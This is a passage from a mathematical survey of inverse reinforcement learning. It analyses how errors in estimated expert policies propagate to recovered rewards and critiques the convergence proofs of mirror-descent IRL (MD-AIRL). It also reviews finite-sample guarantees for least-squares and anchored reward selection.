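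The protection is weak if the expert rarely takes the action. If we swap the two policies in the second row, the expert takes the rare action with probability 0.0001 and the learner with probability 0.01. KL(expert‖learner) is then only 0.0095, but the reward is still wrong by 4.6. Without a floor, a small value of either divergence does not guarantee a small reward error for every expert. The largest difference in log-probabilities is the only measure that always does, and it equals the error in the selected reward divided by λ.

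For a fixed expert who uses every action, the choice of measure affects only the guarantee at a given distance. If any of these measures goes to zero in a state, the learner's action probabilities there converge to the expert's, which are all positive, so the log-probabilities converge too.

The direction of the divergence depends on whose loss an algorithm controls. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for a steep regulariser and an environment in which every policy visits every state, the return a policy gives up under some reward equals its Bregman divergence from the optimal policy for that reward. With entropy as the regulariser, if the learner does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's reward, then KL(learner‖expert) is small on average over the states the learner visits. If the expert's policy is nearly optimal under the learned reward, then KL(expert‖learner) is small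 on average over the states the expert visits. Imitation guarantees are usually of the first kind, so by themselves they leave the rewards of rare actions poorly controlled. Maximum likelihood estimation of the policy instead minimises KL(expert‖learner).

An average reward error is much easier to control than the largest one. Belomestny and colleagues prove that if the learner's probabilities are all at least α, then in each state

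Σ_a π_E(a|s) (log π_E(a|s) − log π̂(a|s))² ≤ (log(1/α) + 2) KL(expert‖learner).

This bound depends on the floor α only through its logarithm. When α is one in a million, the factor is 15.8, compared with 1,000,000 in the bound on the largest error. The result also holds for the least-squares reward, with the squared error multiplied by λ².

The improvement comes from giving rare actions little weight. With the policies exchanged as above, the root mean squared error is 0.05, although the rare action's reward is wrong by 4.6. Such an average is adequate for explaining the expert's existing behaviour but less useful for predicting what happens after a change that makes the rare action attractive.

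### States the expert rarely visits

Averaging over states hides errors in the same way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show that, with enough demonstrations, the absolute difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, summed over actions, is at most √(2ε/λ) on average over the states the expert visits. Here ε is the loss of return they allow the learner. With ε = 0.0002 and λ = 1, the average is at most 0.02. But the sum in a single state is never more than 2, so this result does not limit the policy in a state where the expert spends 1 per cent or less of its discounted time.

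If the expert spends a share ν(s) of its time in state s, the policy error there can be up to 1/ν(s) times the average error. Converting policy error to reward error multiplies this by λ and divides it by the floor p_min, which gives a factor of λ/(ν(s)p_min). With λ = 1, ν(s) = 0.001 and p_min = 0.01, the factor is 100,000. In a finite environment that the expert can fully explore, every share is positive, so convergence on average implies convergence of the reward in each state, though a small reward error may require an extremely accurate policy.

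In a state with a share of zero, the reward may not converge even if the average policy error converges to zero. A learner could alternate there between the policies (0.5, 0.5) and (0.01, 0.99) without increasing its average error, and the selected reward for the first action would alternate between −0.69 and −4.6. An occupancy measure does not determine a policy in such a state, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assign the uniform policy by convention and note that the choice is arbitrary.

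An entropy-regularised expert misses only states that the environment makes unreachable. But a state behind ten successive actions of probability 0.01 has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of being reached by that route, so no realistic record of the expert's behaviour would include it. Lazzati and Metelli require the expert to reach every state, and their algorithm gives every action in an unseen state the reward log π′_min. With a threshold of 0.01, this is −4.6, the lowest reward the algorithm can assign. An agent that maximises this reward therefore has an incentive to avoid unfamiliar states, regardless of the expert's own reward for them.

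Starting the expert in every state with positive probability avoids the difficulty, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest it as a way to satisfy their assumption about visits. In a grid of 36 cells with γ = 0.9, a uniform starting distribution guarantees each cell a share of at least 0.1/36 ≈ 0.0028. This method requires control over where the demonstrations begin, which an observer of commuters or pilots seldom has.

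An anchor can spread errors between states, so if the observer uses one, an arbitrary reward in an unvisited state may also affect the rewards of visited ones. Suppose the reference policy takes the first action in the unvisited state above and then returns to visited states. As the learner's policy alternates in the unvisited state, v changes by 3.9 there and, with γ = 0.9, by 3.5 in any state from which the reference policy enters it directly.

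## Mirror descent: a sequence of policies and rewards

The bounds so far describe what happens to the reward if the policy converges. Han and colleagues provide an algorithm that generates the policies and rewards together, and theorems on when the policies converge. The learner does not know π_E. In each round t it has only an estimate, π̄_{E,t}, which may never stop fluctuating. If the learner copied every estimate, its reward would fluctuate too, so it moves only part of the way towards each one.

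The method adapts mirror descent, which is gradient descent carried out on ∇Ω(w) instead of on w itself:

∇Ω(w_{t+1}) = ∇Ω(w_t) − η_t ∇F_t(w_t),

where F_t is the cost in round t and η_t is the step size. With the quadratic regulariser, ∇Ω(w) = w, and this is ordinary gradient descent.

### One round of the algorithm

Each round has four steps:

1. Estimate the expert's policy from the demonstrations, which gives π̄_{E,t}.
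2. In every state, find the policy π_{t+1} that minimises η_t D_Ω(π‖π̄_{E,t}) + (1 − η_t) D_Ω(π‖π_t).
3. Convert this policy to a reward with the reward operator, ψ_{t+1} = Ψ_Ω(π_{t+1}).
4. Train the agent on ψ_{t+1} with the regulariser Ω, which makes π_{t+1} its unique optimal policy.

The objective in step 2 comes from using the divergence to the estimate, D_Ω(π‖π̄_{E,t}), as the round's loss. Mirror descent replaces this loss with its linear approximation at π_t and adds a penalty, (1/η_t) D_Ω(π‖π_t), for moving away from π_t. Apart from a constant, the linear approximation is D_Ω(π‖π̄_{E,t}) − D_Ω(π‖π_t). Adding the penalty and multiplying by η_t gives the objective.

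To solve it, suppose that π_{t+1} gives every action positive probability. Shifting probability between actions then cannot improve the objective, so its derivative must be the same number c for every action:

η_t(∇Ω(π_{t+1}) − ∇Ω(π̄_{E,t})) + (1 − η_t)(∇Ω(π_{t+1}) − ∇Ω(π_t)) = c.

The weights on ∇Ω(π_{t+1}) add up to 1, so rearranging gives

∇Ω(π_t) − ∇Ω(π_{t+1}) = η_t(∇Ω(π_t) − ∇Ω(π̄_{E,t})) − c.

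Han and colleagues prove this as Lemma 2 of *Appendices for Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), but without c, because they set the derivative to zero and ignore the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. Omitting c is harmless here because it is the same for every action, so it does not affect the policy and the reward operator removes it.

Suppose the learner's current policy for the commuter is (0.7, 0.3), the estimate is (0.8, 0.2) and η_t is ½.

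| | Current | Estimate | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the motorway, quadratic | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Reward gap, quadratic | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the motorway, entropy | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.753 |
| Reward gap, entropy | 0.85 | 1.39 | 1.12 |

In both cases, the reward gap moves exactly halfway. For the quadratic, c is zero, and the probability moves halfway too. For the entropy, c is 0.0067, and the new policy is the normalised geometric mean of the other two.

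### Small steps do not imply convergence

After proving the lemma in their appendix, Han and colleagues make the remark about strong smoothness that we saw in the background. If η_t tends to zero and the gradients stay bounded, the right-hand side of the dual update tends to zero, so successive gradients get closer together. From this they conclude that convergence of the rewards is "reasonable when Ω is strongly smooth".

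But a sequence can take ever smaller steps without converging. For example, the partial sums of 1/t reach only 7.5 after a thousand terms and 14.4 after a million, yet they grow without bound. Strong smoothness rules out this kind of growth because it bounds the gradient, but the rewards could still move back and forth forever without converging.

For example, take the quadratic regulariser with η_t = 1/t, so that each policy is the average of all the estimates so far. Let the estimated probability of the motorway be 0.9 in round 1, 0.6 in rounds 2 and 3, 0.9 in rounds 4 to 7, 0.6 in rounds 8 to 15, and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. The average is 0.7 at the end of each block of 0.6s and about 0.8 at the end of each block of 0.9s. The reward gap therefore swings between 0.4 and about 0.6 indefinitely, even though the policy moves by at most 0.3/t in round t and the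 regulariser is infinitely differentiable.

Small steps do guarantee convergence if their sum is finite, since this limits the total distance the gradient can travel. The learner may then stop before it reaches the expert. Suppose every estimate is exactly (0.8, 0.2), the learner starts at (0.5, 0.5), and η_t = 1/(t + 1)². The fraction of the original distance that remains is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = 1/2,

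so the policy converges to (0.65, 0.35) and the quadratic reward gap to 0.3, half its correct value.

To show this for the rewards, we therefore need to prove separately that the policies converge to the right limit. Since the reward operator is continuous, the rewards then converge to the right limit too.

### The convergence theorems

Han and colleagues define the target policy π_* as the one with the smallest long-run expected divergence to the estimates. All their results assume that Ω is strongly convex, that ∇Ω is Lipschitz and that D_Ω is bounded. For the entropy, the last two conditions require a positive lower bound on the action probabilities, which they suggest building into the policy's parametrisation.

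| Result | Estimates of the expert | Step sizes | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | Noisy, so that no policy has zero expected divergence to them | η_t → 0 and Σ η_t = ∞ | Expected divergence D_Ω(π_*‖π_t) tends to zero if and only if the steps meet these conditions |
| Theorem 2 | Exact | Σ η_t = ∞ | The policy converges to π_E, at a geometric rate if the step size is constant |
| Proposition 1 | Noisy, with π_E outside the class of policies the learner can represent | Σ η_t = ∞ and Σ η_t² < ∞ | The policy converges to π_* with probability one |

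Step sizes that sum to infinity let the learner move any distance, and shrinking them averages out the noise. Step sizes of 1/√t meet the conditions of Theorem 1 but not those of Proposition 1, because their squares also sum to infinity. Step sizes of 4/(t + 1) meet the conditions of both.

For these last steps, Theorem 1 also gives a rate. Write A_t for the largest expected divergence D_Ω(π_*‖π_t) in any state, and z for 1/ω times the expected squared distance between ∇Ω(π̄_{E,t}) and ∇Ω(π_*). The proof shows that, from some round n onwards,

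A_{t+1} ≤ (1 − η_t/2) A_t + z η_t².

Each round thus removes a fraction of the existing error and adds some noise. Putting in η_t = 4/(t + 1) and multiplying by t(t + 1) gives

t(t + 1) A_{t+1} ≤ (t − 1)t A_t + 16z.

Adding up these inequalities from round n to round T leaves

A_T ≤ n(n − 1)A_n / (T(T − 1)) + 16z/T.

The learner's starting error thus fades as 1/T² and the effect of noise as 1/T. Divergence is comparable to squared distance, so the typical policy error falls as 1/√T. By the bound for strongly smooth regularisers, the error in the selected reward falls at the same rate, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

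With a constant step η, the noise never averages out completely. If the errors in the estimates are independent and the regulariser is quadratic, the learner ends up with η/(2 − η) times the variance of a single estimate. This factor is a third for η = 0.5 and about 5 per cent for η = 0.1.

Han and colleagues found that smaller steps helped in a test with Gaussian policies and unreliable estimates. With the entropy and a constant step size of 1, where the policy copies every estimate, the average divergence from the expert after 100 steps was 0.086. When the step size fell from 1 to 0.1 over the run, the divergence was 0.0071.

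### Checking the proofs

The proofs adapt those in *Convergence of Online Mirror Descent* (Lei and Zhou, 2018), which studies a learner that receives one data point at a time. Lei and Zhou assume that the data points are independent and that the regulariser is defined on the whole space. Han and colleagues have to replace both assumptions, because their estimates may come from any procedure and their policies must be probability distributions.

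**Independence.** Theorem 1 is false as stated. Suppose a coin toss before round 1 decides whether every estimate will be (0.9, 0.1) or every estimate will be (0.7, 0.3). All the theorem's stated assumptions hold, and with the quadratic regulariser, the policy with the smallest expected divergence is (0.8, 0.2). But the learner converges to whichever estimate the toss selected.

The proof goes wrong where it drops the term

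η_t ⟨∇Ω(π_*) − ∇Ω(π̄_{E,t}), π_* − π_t⟩

on taking expectations. This is legitimate if the error in ∇Ω(π̄_{E,t}) averages to zero given everything that happened before round t. Lei and Zhou's independent data points ensure the corresponding condition in their setting, and adding it to Theorem 1 removes the counterexample. It is a demanding condition in practice. Estimates computed from one fixed set of demonstrations share the same sampling error, much as the estimates in the example share one coin toss, so running more rounds does not average it away.

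**Cocoercivity.** To control the noise, the proof uses the inequality

‖∇Ω(π_t) − ∇Ω(π_*)‖² ≤ L ⟨∇Ω(π_t) − ∇Ω(π_*), π_t − π_*⟩,

known as cocoercivity. Han and colleagues' appendix derives it from the Lipschitz condition alone. For convex functions on the whole space, the Baillon–Haddad theorem justifies this. Pérez-Aros and Vilches (2019), in *An enhanced Baillon-Haddad theorem for convex functions on convex sets*, extend the theorem to functions defined only on an open convex set, provided that distance comes from an inner product, as Euclidean distance does. Wachsmuth and Wachsmuth (2022), in *A simple proof of the Baillon–Haddad theorem on open subsets of Hilbert spaces*, give a shorter proof, and note that nobody knows whether the result holds for general norms. Han and colleagues allow norms other than the Euclidean one.

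A more basic problem is that the set of probability distributions is not open. With two actions it is a line segment in the plane, and the component of a function's gradient perpendicular to the segment can change without affecting the function's values on it. Drori (2018), in *On the Properties of Convex Functions over Open Sets*, mentions the function f(x, y) = xy, which is convex on the line y = 0 because it is zero there. Its gradient there is (0, x), which changes along the line, so the left-hand side of the inequality is positive but the right-hand side is zero.

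The same thing can happen with a regulariser. Take

Ω(p) = ½‖p‖² + 3p_1(p_1 + p_2 − 1),

which equals the quadratic for every probability distribution. Between (0.7, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.2), its gradient changes by (0.4, 0.2), which has squared length 0.2. The inner product is 0.02 and L is √10 ≈ 3.16, so the inequality would require 0.2 ≤ 0.063. Smoothness on the simplex alone therefore does not support the step as printed.

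Fortunately, the theorem also assumes strong convexity, which repairs the step for any norm. The Lipschitz condition gives ‖∇Ω(π_t) − ∇Ω(π_*)‖² ≤ L²‖π_t − π_*‖², and strong convexity bounds ‖π_t − π_*‖² by 1/ω times the inner product. Together they give

‖∇Ω(π_t) − ∇Ω(π_*)‖² ≤ (L²/ω) ⟨∇Ω(π_t) − ∇Ω(π_*), π_t − π_*⟩.

In the example the right-hand side is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, so the inequality just holds. The rest of the argument works with L²/ω in place of L. The only drawback is that the bound on A_{t+1} takes effect later, once η_t is below ω²/(2L²) instead of ω/(2L).

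**The lower bound.** Theorem 1 also includes a claim that the error cannot fall faster than 1/T. Its proof uses a stronger inequality,

D_Ω(p‖p′) ≥ ‖∇Ω(p) − ∇Ω(p′)‖²/(2L),

which can fail even on an open set. Drori constructs a convex function on a half-plane with L = 1 for which the left-hand side is 0.737 and the right-hand side 0.762. Strong convexity again supplies a weaker version that would do.

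This claim is not very informative, though, because it concerns the learner's divergence to the current estimate, which never falls to zero when the estimates are noisy, no matter how good the learner is. The lower bound that Lei and Zhou prove on the divergence to the optimum is more informative.

**Step sizes in Theorem 2.** Theorem 2 requires the step sizes to have an infinite sum, but it does not mention the limit on step size that its proof in the appendix uses. Without that limit, the learner may never reach the expert. With exact estimates and the quadratic regulariser, each round multiplies the difference between the learner and the expert by 1 − η_t, where η_t is the step size. If the step size is always 2, a learner that starts at (0.7, 0.3) alternates between that point and (0.9, 0.1), and never reaches the expert at (0.8, 0.2). In the Gaussian test with the quadratic regulariser,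 the average divergence after 100 steps was 0.69 with a constant step size of 2, compared with 0.02 when the step size fell from 1 to 0.1.

Han and colleagues also claim that the algorithm's regret is of order 1/T. Regret here is the learner's average divergence to the estimates minus that of the best fixed policy. The claim holds for exact estimates and a suitable constant step size, because the divergences then shrink geometrically and have a finite sum. For noisy estimates they cite Proposition 1, which gives no rate. For the quadratic with independent errors and a step size of 1/t, the excess divergence in round t is proportional to 1/t, so the regret over T rounds is of order (log T)/T.

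### A shorter argument for the entropy and the quadratic

For these two regularisers, we can prove that the rewards converge without going through the policies. Suppose that no step exceeds 1 and, for the entropy, that every estimate gives every action positive probability. The dual update then says that, apart from the constant c,

∇Ω(π_{t+1}) = (1 − η_t)∇Ω(π_t) + η_t ∇Ω(π̄_{E,t}).

The learner's gradient is thus a weighted average of the gradients at the estimates, and with η_t = 1/t it is their plain average. If the gradients at the estimates are independent draws from one distribution with a finite mean, this average converges by the law of large numbers. The selected reward is the gradient minus a baseline that varies continuously with the gradient, so the reward converges too. The policy also converges because Ω is strongly convex.

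This argument does not use strong smoothness. For the entropy, it requires log π̄_{E,t} to have a finite mean, which rules out estimates that ever give an action zero probability. A single such estimate would set the learner's probability for that action to zero, and with steps below 1 the geometric mean would keep it at zero in every later round.

Lei and Zhou also assume less than strong smoothness. They require the regulariser's gradient to be continuous at the optimum and to grow no faster than linearly, and they give examples of regularisers that meet these conditions without being strongly smooth. On a bounded set such as the simplex, the growth condition means that the gradient is bounded. The Tsallis regulariser with q = 3/2 meets both conditions. For such a regulariser, if the expected distance between the policy and its limit tends to zero, so does the expected error in the selected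 reward.

### Where the sequence settles

Han and colleagues characterise the limit by setting the derivative of the expected divergence to zero:

∇Ω(π_*) = lim E[∇Ω(π̄_{E,t})].

The learner therefore averages gradients rather than probabilities. The two averages are equivalent with the quadratic regulariser but not with the entropy. Suppose each estimate for the commuter is independently (0.9, 0.1) or (0.7, 0.3), with equal probability. The average probability of taking the motorway is 0.8, which is correct, so the quadratic reward gap converges to its correct value, 0.6. The entropy learner averages the log-odds, 2.20 and 0.85, so it converges to a reward gap of 1.52 instead of 1.39 and takes the motorway with probability 0.82.

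The discrepancy is larger for rare actions. If the expert takes an action with probability 0.01, and each estimate of that probability is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.0199, the estimates are correct on average. But as the algorithm runs, the entropy learner's reward gap converges to 6.55 instead of the correct 4.60.

Errors in the demonstrations have a similar effect under either regulariser. If the record shows the wrong road on 10 per cent of mornings, the recorded frequency of the motorway is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Accurate estimates of this frequency lead to a reward gap of 0.48 under the quadratic and 1.05 under the entropy, which are too small by about a fifth and a quarter respectively. The learner cannot detect this from the algorithm's behaviour, because its policies and rewards converge just as they would with correct data.

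The formula for the limit can also fail when the learner can represent only some policies. If the expert took the motorway with probability 0.8 but the learner could take it with probability at most 0.75, the closest the learner could get would be 0.75. The derivative is not zero there, so the formula fails, even though Proposition 1 is meant to cover this kind of situation. The selected reward would converge to the one for (0.75, 0.25).

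Even if the limit is exactly π_E, the algorithm returns the operator's reward for that policy, which need not be the expert's own.

### The algorithm in practice

Han and colleagues combine the method with adversarial training to apply it to large problems, and call this version MD-AIRL. One classifier learns to distinguish the expert's states from the learner's. A second trains a neural network to estimate the expert's policy by comparing the expert's actions with the learner's. A reward network then minimises the weighted divergences of step 2, and the agent trains on its output. Because the estimates depend on the learner's behaviour, they lack the independence the theorems require.

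The reward also differs from the one in the theory. The agent receives

λψ(s, a) + d(s),

where d(s) is the output of the state classifier. Ideally it is the logarithm of how much more often the expert visits s than the learner does. This term draws the agent towards the expert's states and vanishes once the two visit every state equally often. Until then it can change the optimal policy, and the full reward converges only if the classifier does too. Han and colleagues acknowledge this "impurity" as a limitation.

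The baseline was RAIRL, the adversarial method of Jeon and colleagues, which uses the same reward operator but targets the expert's policy directly in every round. The simplest comparison used a single state with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 actions. The expert chose among them by softmax with random scores, and the learner saw samples of only 16 actions. The table gives the number of actions times the final divergence from the expert, averaged over five runs.

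| Regulariser | Actions | RAIRL | MD-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 100 | 2.55 | 2.28 |
| Entropy | 1,000 | 140.3 | 125.3 |
| Tsallis, q = 2 | 100 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Tsallis, q = 2 | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Tsallis, q = 2 | 10,000 | 4.95 | 4.21 |

MD-AIRL had the lower average divergence throughout, but its advantage with the entropy regulariser was small compared with the variation between runs. At 1,000 actions, the standard deviations were 87.5 for RAIRL and 61 for MD-AIRL. With the Tsallis regulariser and the same number of actions, they were 0.13 and 0.03, so the drop in average divergence from 0.55 for RAIRL to 0.24 for MD-AIRL is much clearer.

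This experiment could have measured the error in the reward directly, because with one state and entropy regularisation, the random scores that generated the expert's policy are its true rewards, up to a constant. The divergence gives a rough estimate of the error, since it is about half the variance of the error in the log-probabilities when that error is small. For MD-AIRL at 1,000 actions, the divergence is 125.3/1,000 = 0.125, which suggests a typical error of about 0.5 in the rewards of the actions the learner takes. The divergence is a poor guide to the error in the rewards of actions the learner neglects.

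Han and colleagues then tested both methods on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that is a common benchmark for control. MD-AIRL had the higher average score in 30 of 32 combinations of task, regulariser and number of demonstrations (4 or 100). It also did better in all 16 comparisons that used noisy demonstrations, though both methods scored lower as the noise grew. On the Ant task with the entropy regulariser, for example, raising the noise scale from 0.01 to 0.5 lowered MD-AIRL's score from 4,658 to 4,284 and RAIRL's from 4,494 to 3,778.

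These scores measure how well the agent performed the task, and the divergences measure how closely it matched the expert. An agent can do well on both with a reward that differs from the expert's by shaping, so neither measures reward recovery. Han and colleagues did compare rewards in another test, where a point moved towards one of four goals, but only by plotting their surfaces. The surface for MD-AIRL became flatter as the learner approached the expert. For the entropy, this flattening follows from the operator, because the plotted quantity is the logarithm of the ratio between two policies, which goes to zero as the policies converge.

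### Later work that measures the reward

Wu, Ke and Wu (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion*, do compare the learned reward with the expert's true reward. Their agent maximises its long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum, so the observer does not need to know the expert's discount factor. Their method, inverse policy mirror descent, improves the policy by mirror descent for the current reward, then takes a gradient step on the reward to reduce the gap between the expert's and the learner's average rewards. The reward has its own parameters and is not a function of the current policy. In the theory, the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, and the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to reach accuracy ε.

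They measure the error with the span seminorm, which is the largest entry of the difference between two rewards minus the smallest. Adding a constant to one of the rewards does not change this error. They report that their method notably reduced the error in the recovered reward.

The span seminorm ignores only constants, so it is a stricter test than the quotient norm, which also ignores shaping. In the two-state environment, when an agent maximises its average reward, shaping with v = (0, 10) subtracts 10 from the reward for switching out of state 1 and adds 10 to the reward for switching out of state 2. The quotient norm of the difference is zero, but its span is 20. A small span error shows that the learner has found nearly the right reward, up to a constant. Wu and colleagues do not prove that convergence of the policy guarantees a small span error, and shaping makes that guarantee impossible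 when the reward is unrestricted.

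## How errors in finite demonstrations reach the reward

As we saw with mirror descent, running more rounds does not remove the sampling error in a fixed set of demonstrations. Suppose the commuter happens to take the motorway on 84 of 100 recorded mornings. Under entropy regularisation, a method that fits this record closely will estimate the reward gap at about log(84/16) = 1.66 instead of the true 1.39. The size of such errors depends on the amount of data and on how the observer selects the reward, and published guarantees bound different errors.

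### What the guarantees bound

In *Convergence of a Model-Free Entropy-Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Renard and colleagues (2024) bound the expert's suboptimality under the learned reward, meaning the regularised return the expert loses by not following the optimal policy for that reward. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng and colleagues (2022) prove convergence to a stationary point of the likelihood, where its derivative with respect to the reward's parameters is zero. Other results bound the error in those parameters or in the reward itself.

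The expert can be nearly optimal under a recovered reward that is far from the true one. It is exactly optimal for every shaped version of its reward, and these versions can be arbitrarily far apart. Even when a selection rule removes the shaping, the recovered rewards for rare actions can be badly wrong with almost no loss in the expert's return.

A small derivative of the likelihood can be misleading in the same way. For the commuter, the derivative of the average log-likelihood with respect to the reward gap is the expert's probability of taking the motorway minus the learner's. If the expert's probability is 0.9999, the true gap is 9.2, but the absolute value of the derivative is below 0.001 at every gap above 6.8, even 50.

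At a stationary point, the learner's policy may not even match the expert's. Suppose the learner writes the reward gap as θ², as a crude stand-in for a neural network. The derivative is then 2θ times the difference in probabilities, which is zero at θ = 0, where the learner chooses each road half the time although the expert takes the motorway on 80 per cent of mornings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show in their 2026 paper on fast rates that when transitions are random, fitting a reward by maximum likelihood to finite data is in general a nonconvex problem, so a zero derivative does not guarantee the best fit.

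### The least-squares reward

Belomestny and colleagues bound the error in the reward itself, for an expert with entropy regularisation. Each choice of value function f gives one compatible reward,

f(s) + λ log π_E(a|s) − γE[f(s′)].

This is the soft Bellman residual, the part of the action value that future values do not explain. Belomestny and colleagues choose the f that minimises the mean squared residual, weighting each state-action pair by how often the expert visits it in the long run. This rule attributes as much of the behaviour as possible to future values, whereas the reward operator sets all future values to zero.

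Exactly one f achieves the minimum. To see why, let ‖·‖ be the root mean square under the expert's long-run distribution. Averaging over next states cannot increase a mean square, and the next state has the same long-run distribution as the current one, so

‖f(s) − γE[f(s′)]‖ ≥ ‖f‖ − γ‖f‖ = (1 − γ)‖f‖.

Two different functions f therefore give different shaping terms, and the mean squared residual is a strictly convex quadratic in f.

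In the two-state example, the expert spends 4/7 of its time staying in state 1 and 1/7 on each of the other three state-action pairs. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the minimising f is (5.68, 5.24).

| State and action | Long-run frequency | Least-squares reward | Shortest reward with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 4/7 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 1, switch | 1/7 | −0.65 | −0.36 |
| 2, stay | 1/7 | −0.17 | 0.09 |
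| 2, switch | 1/7 | −0.56 | −0.33 |

Both rewards produce the expert's policy, and they differ only because of the weights. The expert's actual reward for switching out of state 2 was 9.31, so neither estimates it well. Guarantees for this method bound the distance to the least-squares reward, and they bound the distance to the expert's own reward only if the two rewards are the same.

### How policy error propagates

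The observer has an estimate π̂ in place of π_E. Suppose for now that the observer knows the transition law and the expert's long-run distribution. The least-squares rule is then a projection, like the shortest-reward rule, and the same projection applies to the estimated and the true policy. A projection cannot lengthen a vector, so

‖R̂ − R_LS‖ ≤ λ‖log π̂ − log π_E‖,

where R̂ is the estimated reward and R_LS the least-squares reward for π_E. Suppose the estimated probability of staying in state 1 is 0.81 instead of 0.80. The log-policy then has a root-mean-square error of 0.0215, and the projection reduces the error in the reward to 0.0172.

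This bound has no factor of 1/(1 − γ), although bounds involving value functions usually do. The minimising f can change by up to 1/(1 − γ) times the log-policy error. But the reward depends on f only through the shaping term, which changes by no more than the log-policy does.

Belomestny and colleagues then bound the log-policy error by the KL divergence, at the cost of the factor log(1/α) + 2 that we met earlier, where α is a floor on the probabilities in the policy class. Their Theorem 4.5 combines the two steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a numerical constant,

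‖R̂ − R_LS‖² ≤ λ²(log(1/α) + 2)(Δ + C_N τ/N).

The quantities in the last bracket are:

- *Δ*, the smallest value that the KL divergence from the expert plus the fitting penalty takes over the policy class. It stays positive, however much data there is, if the class excludes the expert's policy.
- *N*, the number of observed steps.
- *τ*, the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps the expert takes to forget where it started. Successive steps resemble one another, so N steps are worth about N/τ independent observations.
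- *C_N*, which measures the size of the policy class and grows with log N and log(1/δ).

If the policy class has a fixed size and contains the expert's policy, and there is no penalty, the squared error falls as 1/N up to logarithmic factors, where N is the amount of data. A hundred times more data therefore reduces the reward error about tenfold.

### Rates for continuous states

When states are continuous, no fixed class is likely to contain the policy. Belomestny and colleagues assume that the action values are smooth functions of a d-dimensional state, with smoothness β, which is roughly the number of derivatives they have. They use neural networks that grow with the data. A larger network approximates the policy better but is harder to estimate, and balancing the two errors gives a squared reward error of order

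(λ²|A|τ/N)^(2β/(2β + d)),

again apart from logarithms. The table shows the consequences for β = 2.

| Dimension of the state | Squared error falls as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N^(−4/5) | 5.7 times as much |
| 4 | N^(−1/2) | 16 times as much |
| 12 | N^(−1/4) | 256 times as much |

No estimator can improve on this exponent. To prove this, Belomestny and colleagues divide the state space into small cubes of width h. In each cube, the expert may or may not have a slight extra preference for one action over another, of size about h^β, the most the smoothness assumption allows. The expert visits each cube on about Nh^d of N steps, and each visit gives information of order h^(2β)/(λ²|A|) about a given preference. If the total information from these visits is small, the observer can do little better than guess which preferences exist, and makes a squared error of order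 h^(2β). Choosing the largest h that keeps the total information small gives the rate above, without τ or the logarithms.

The lower bound applies even if the observer knows the transition law and the shaping function f, because the experts in the construction differ only in their policies. So the slow rate comes from estimating the log-policy. However, the two bounds have slightly different targets, since the lower bound holds f fixed, whereas the f that selects the least-squares reward changes with the policy.

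### When the observer does not know the dynamics

The projection requires the transition law and the expert's long-run distribution, which observers seldom know. Belomestny and colleagues therefore replace it with a computation on p basis functions of the state. Their algorithm takes the estimated policy and processes a second, independent expert trajectory one transition at a time. It updates auxiliary averages faster than the coefficients of f, so the averages have nearly converged each time the coefficients change.

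Three more errors add to the policy error already discussed. The basis functions approximate the transition law imperfectly, which adds a term of order p^(−β/d)/(1 − γ). Using the estimated policy inside the projection adds the policy error again, multiplied by up to 1/(1 − γ)⁴. Stopping the algorithm after N updates adds a term of order 1/√N.

With γ = 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ is 10,000, whereas the exact projection did not amplify the policy error. This is an upper bound, so the actual error may be much smaller. But the constants also grow when the basis functions are large or nearly redundant, and one constant contains the sixteenth power of the basis functions' largest length. The theorem therefore guarantees little at realistic sample sizes, and it does not give a rate for increasing p as data accumulate.

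### Classification, regression and an anchor

An observer who knows something about the reward's level can aim for the expert's own reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives a finite-sample guarantee for the anchoring rule, which fixes the average reward g(s) under a reference policy ν. Its method, GenPQR, has three steps, with λ = 1:

1. Estimate log π_E with any classifier that outputs probabilities.
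2. Treat log π̂(a|s) − g(s) as a reward, and estimate the action values Q(s, a) of an agent that follows ν after its first action.
3. Report r̂(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − Σ_b ν(b|s)Q̂(s, b) + g(s).

The second step is ordinary policy evaluation. One method starts from Q = 0 and repeatedly uses regression to predict, from the state and action, the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state. When γ = 0.9, the influence of the starting guess shrinks by a factor of 100 after 44 regressions.

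Let ‖·‖ now be the root mean square over the state-action pairs in the data, and let Q be the exact solution of step 2 for the estimated policy. Theorem 3 states that

‖r̂ − r‖ ≤ √C₁ { ‖Q̂ − Q‖ + (1 + γ√C/(1 − γ)) ‖log π̂ − log π_E‖ }.

The first term in the braces is the regression error, and the second is the classifier error. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because an error that recurs at each step accumulates, as it does with any anchor.

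The constants C₁ and C measure how well the data cover what the reference policy does. C₁ is the largest ratio of the reference policy's probability of an action to the expert's. C is C₁ multiplied by two further ratios:

- the largest ratio of the reference policy's long-run frequency of a state to that state's frequency in the data;
- the largest ratio of a state's frequency one step after the data to its long-run frequency under the reference policy.

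These ratios all equal 1 if the expert follows the reference policy and the data come from its long-run distribution. But if the reference policy always takes an anchor action that the expert takes 1 per cent of the time, then C₁ = 100. With γ = 0.9, the bound multiplies the log-policy error by 10 × (1 + 9 × 10) = 910, even if the other two ratios are 1.

In the two-state example, with "stay" anchored at zero in both states, C₁ and C are both 2, and the bound multiplies the log-policy error by 19. By this bound, overestimating the probability of staying in state 1 by 0.01 causes a reward error of at most 0.42. The actual error is 0.079, more than four times the error under the least-squares rule. Here the least-squares reward is easier to estimate than the anchored reward, but if the anchor is right, only the anchored reward equals the expert's.

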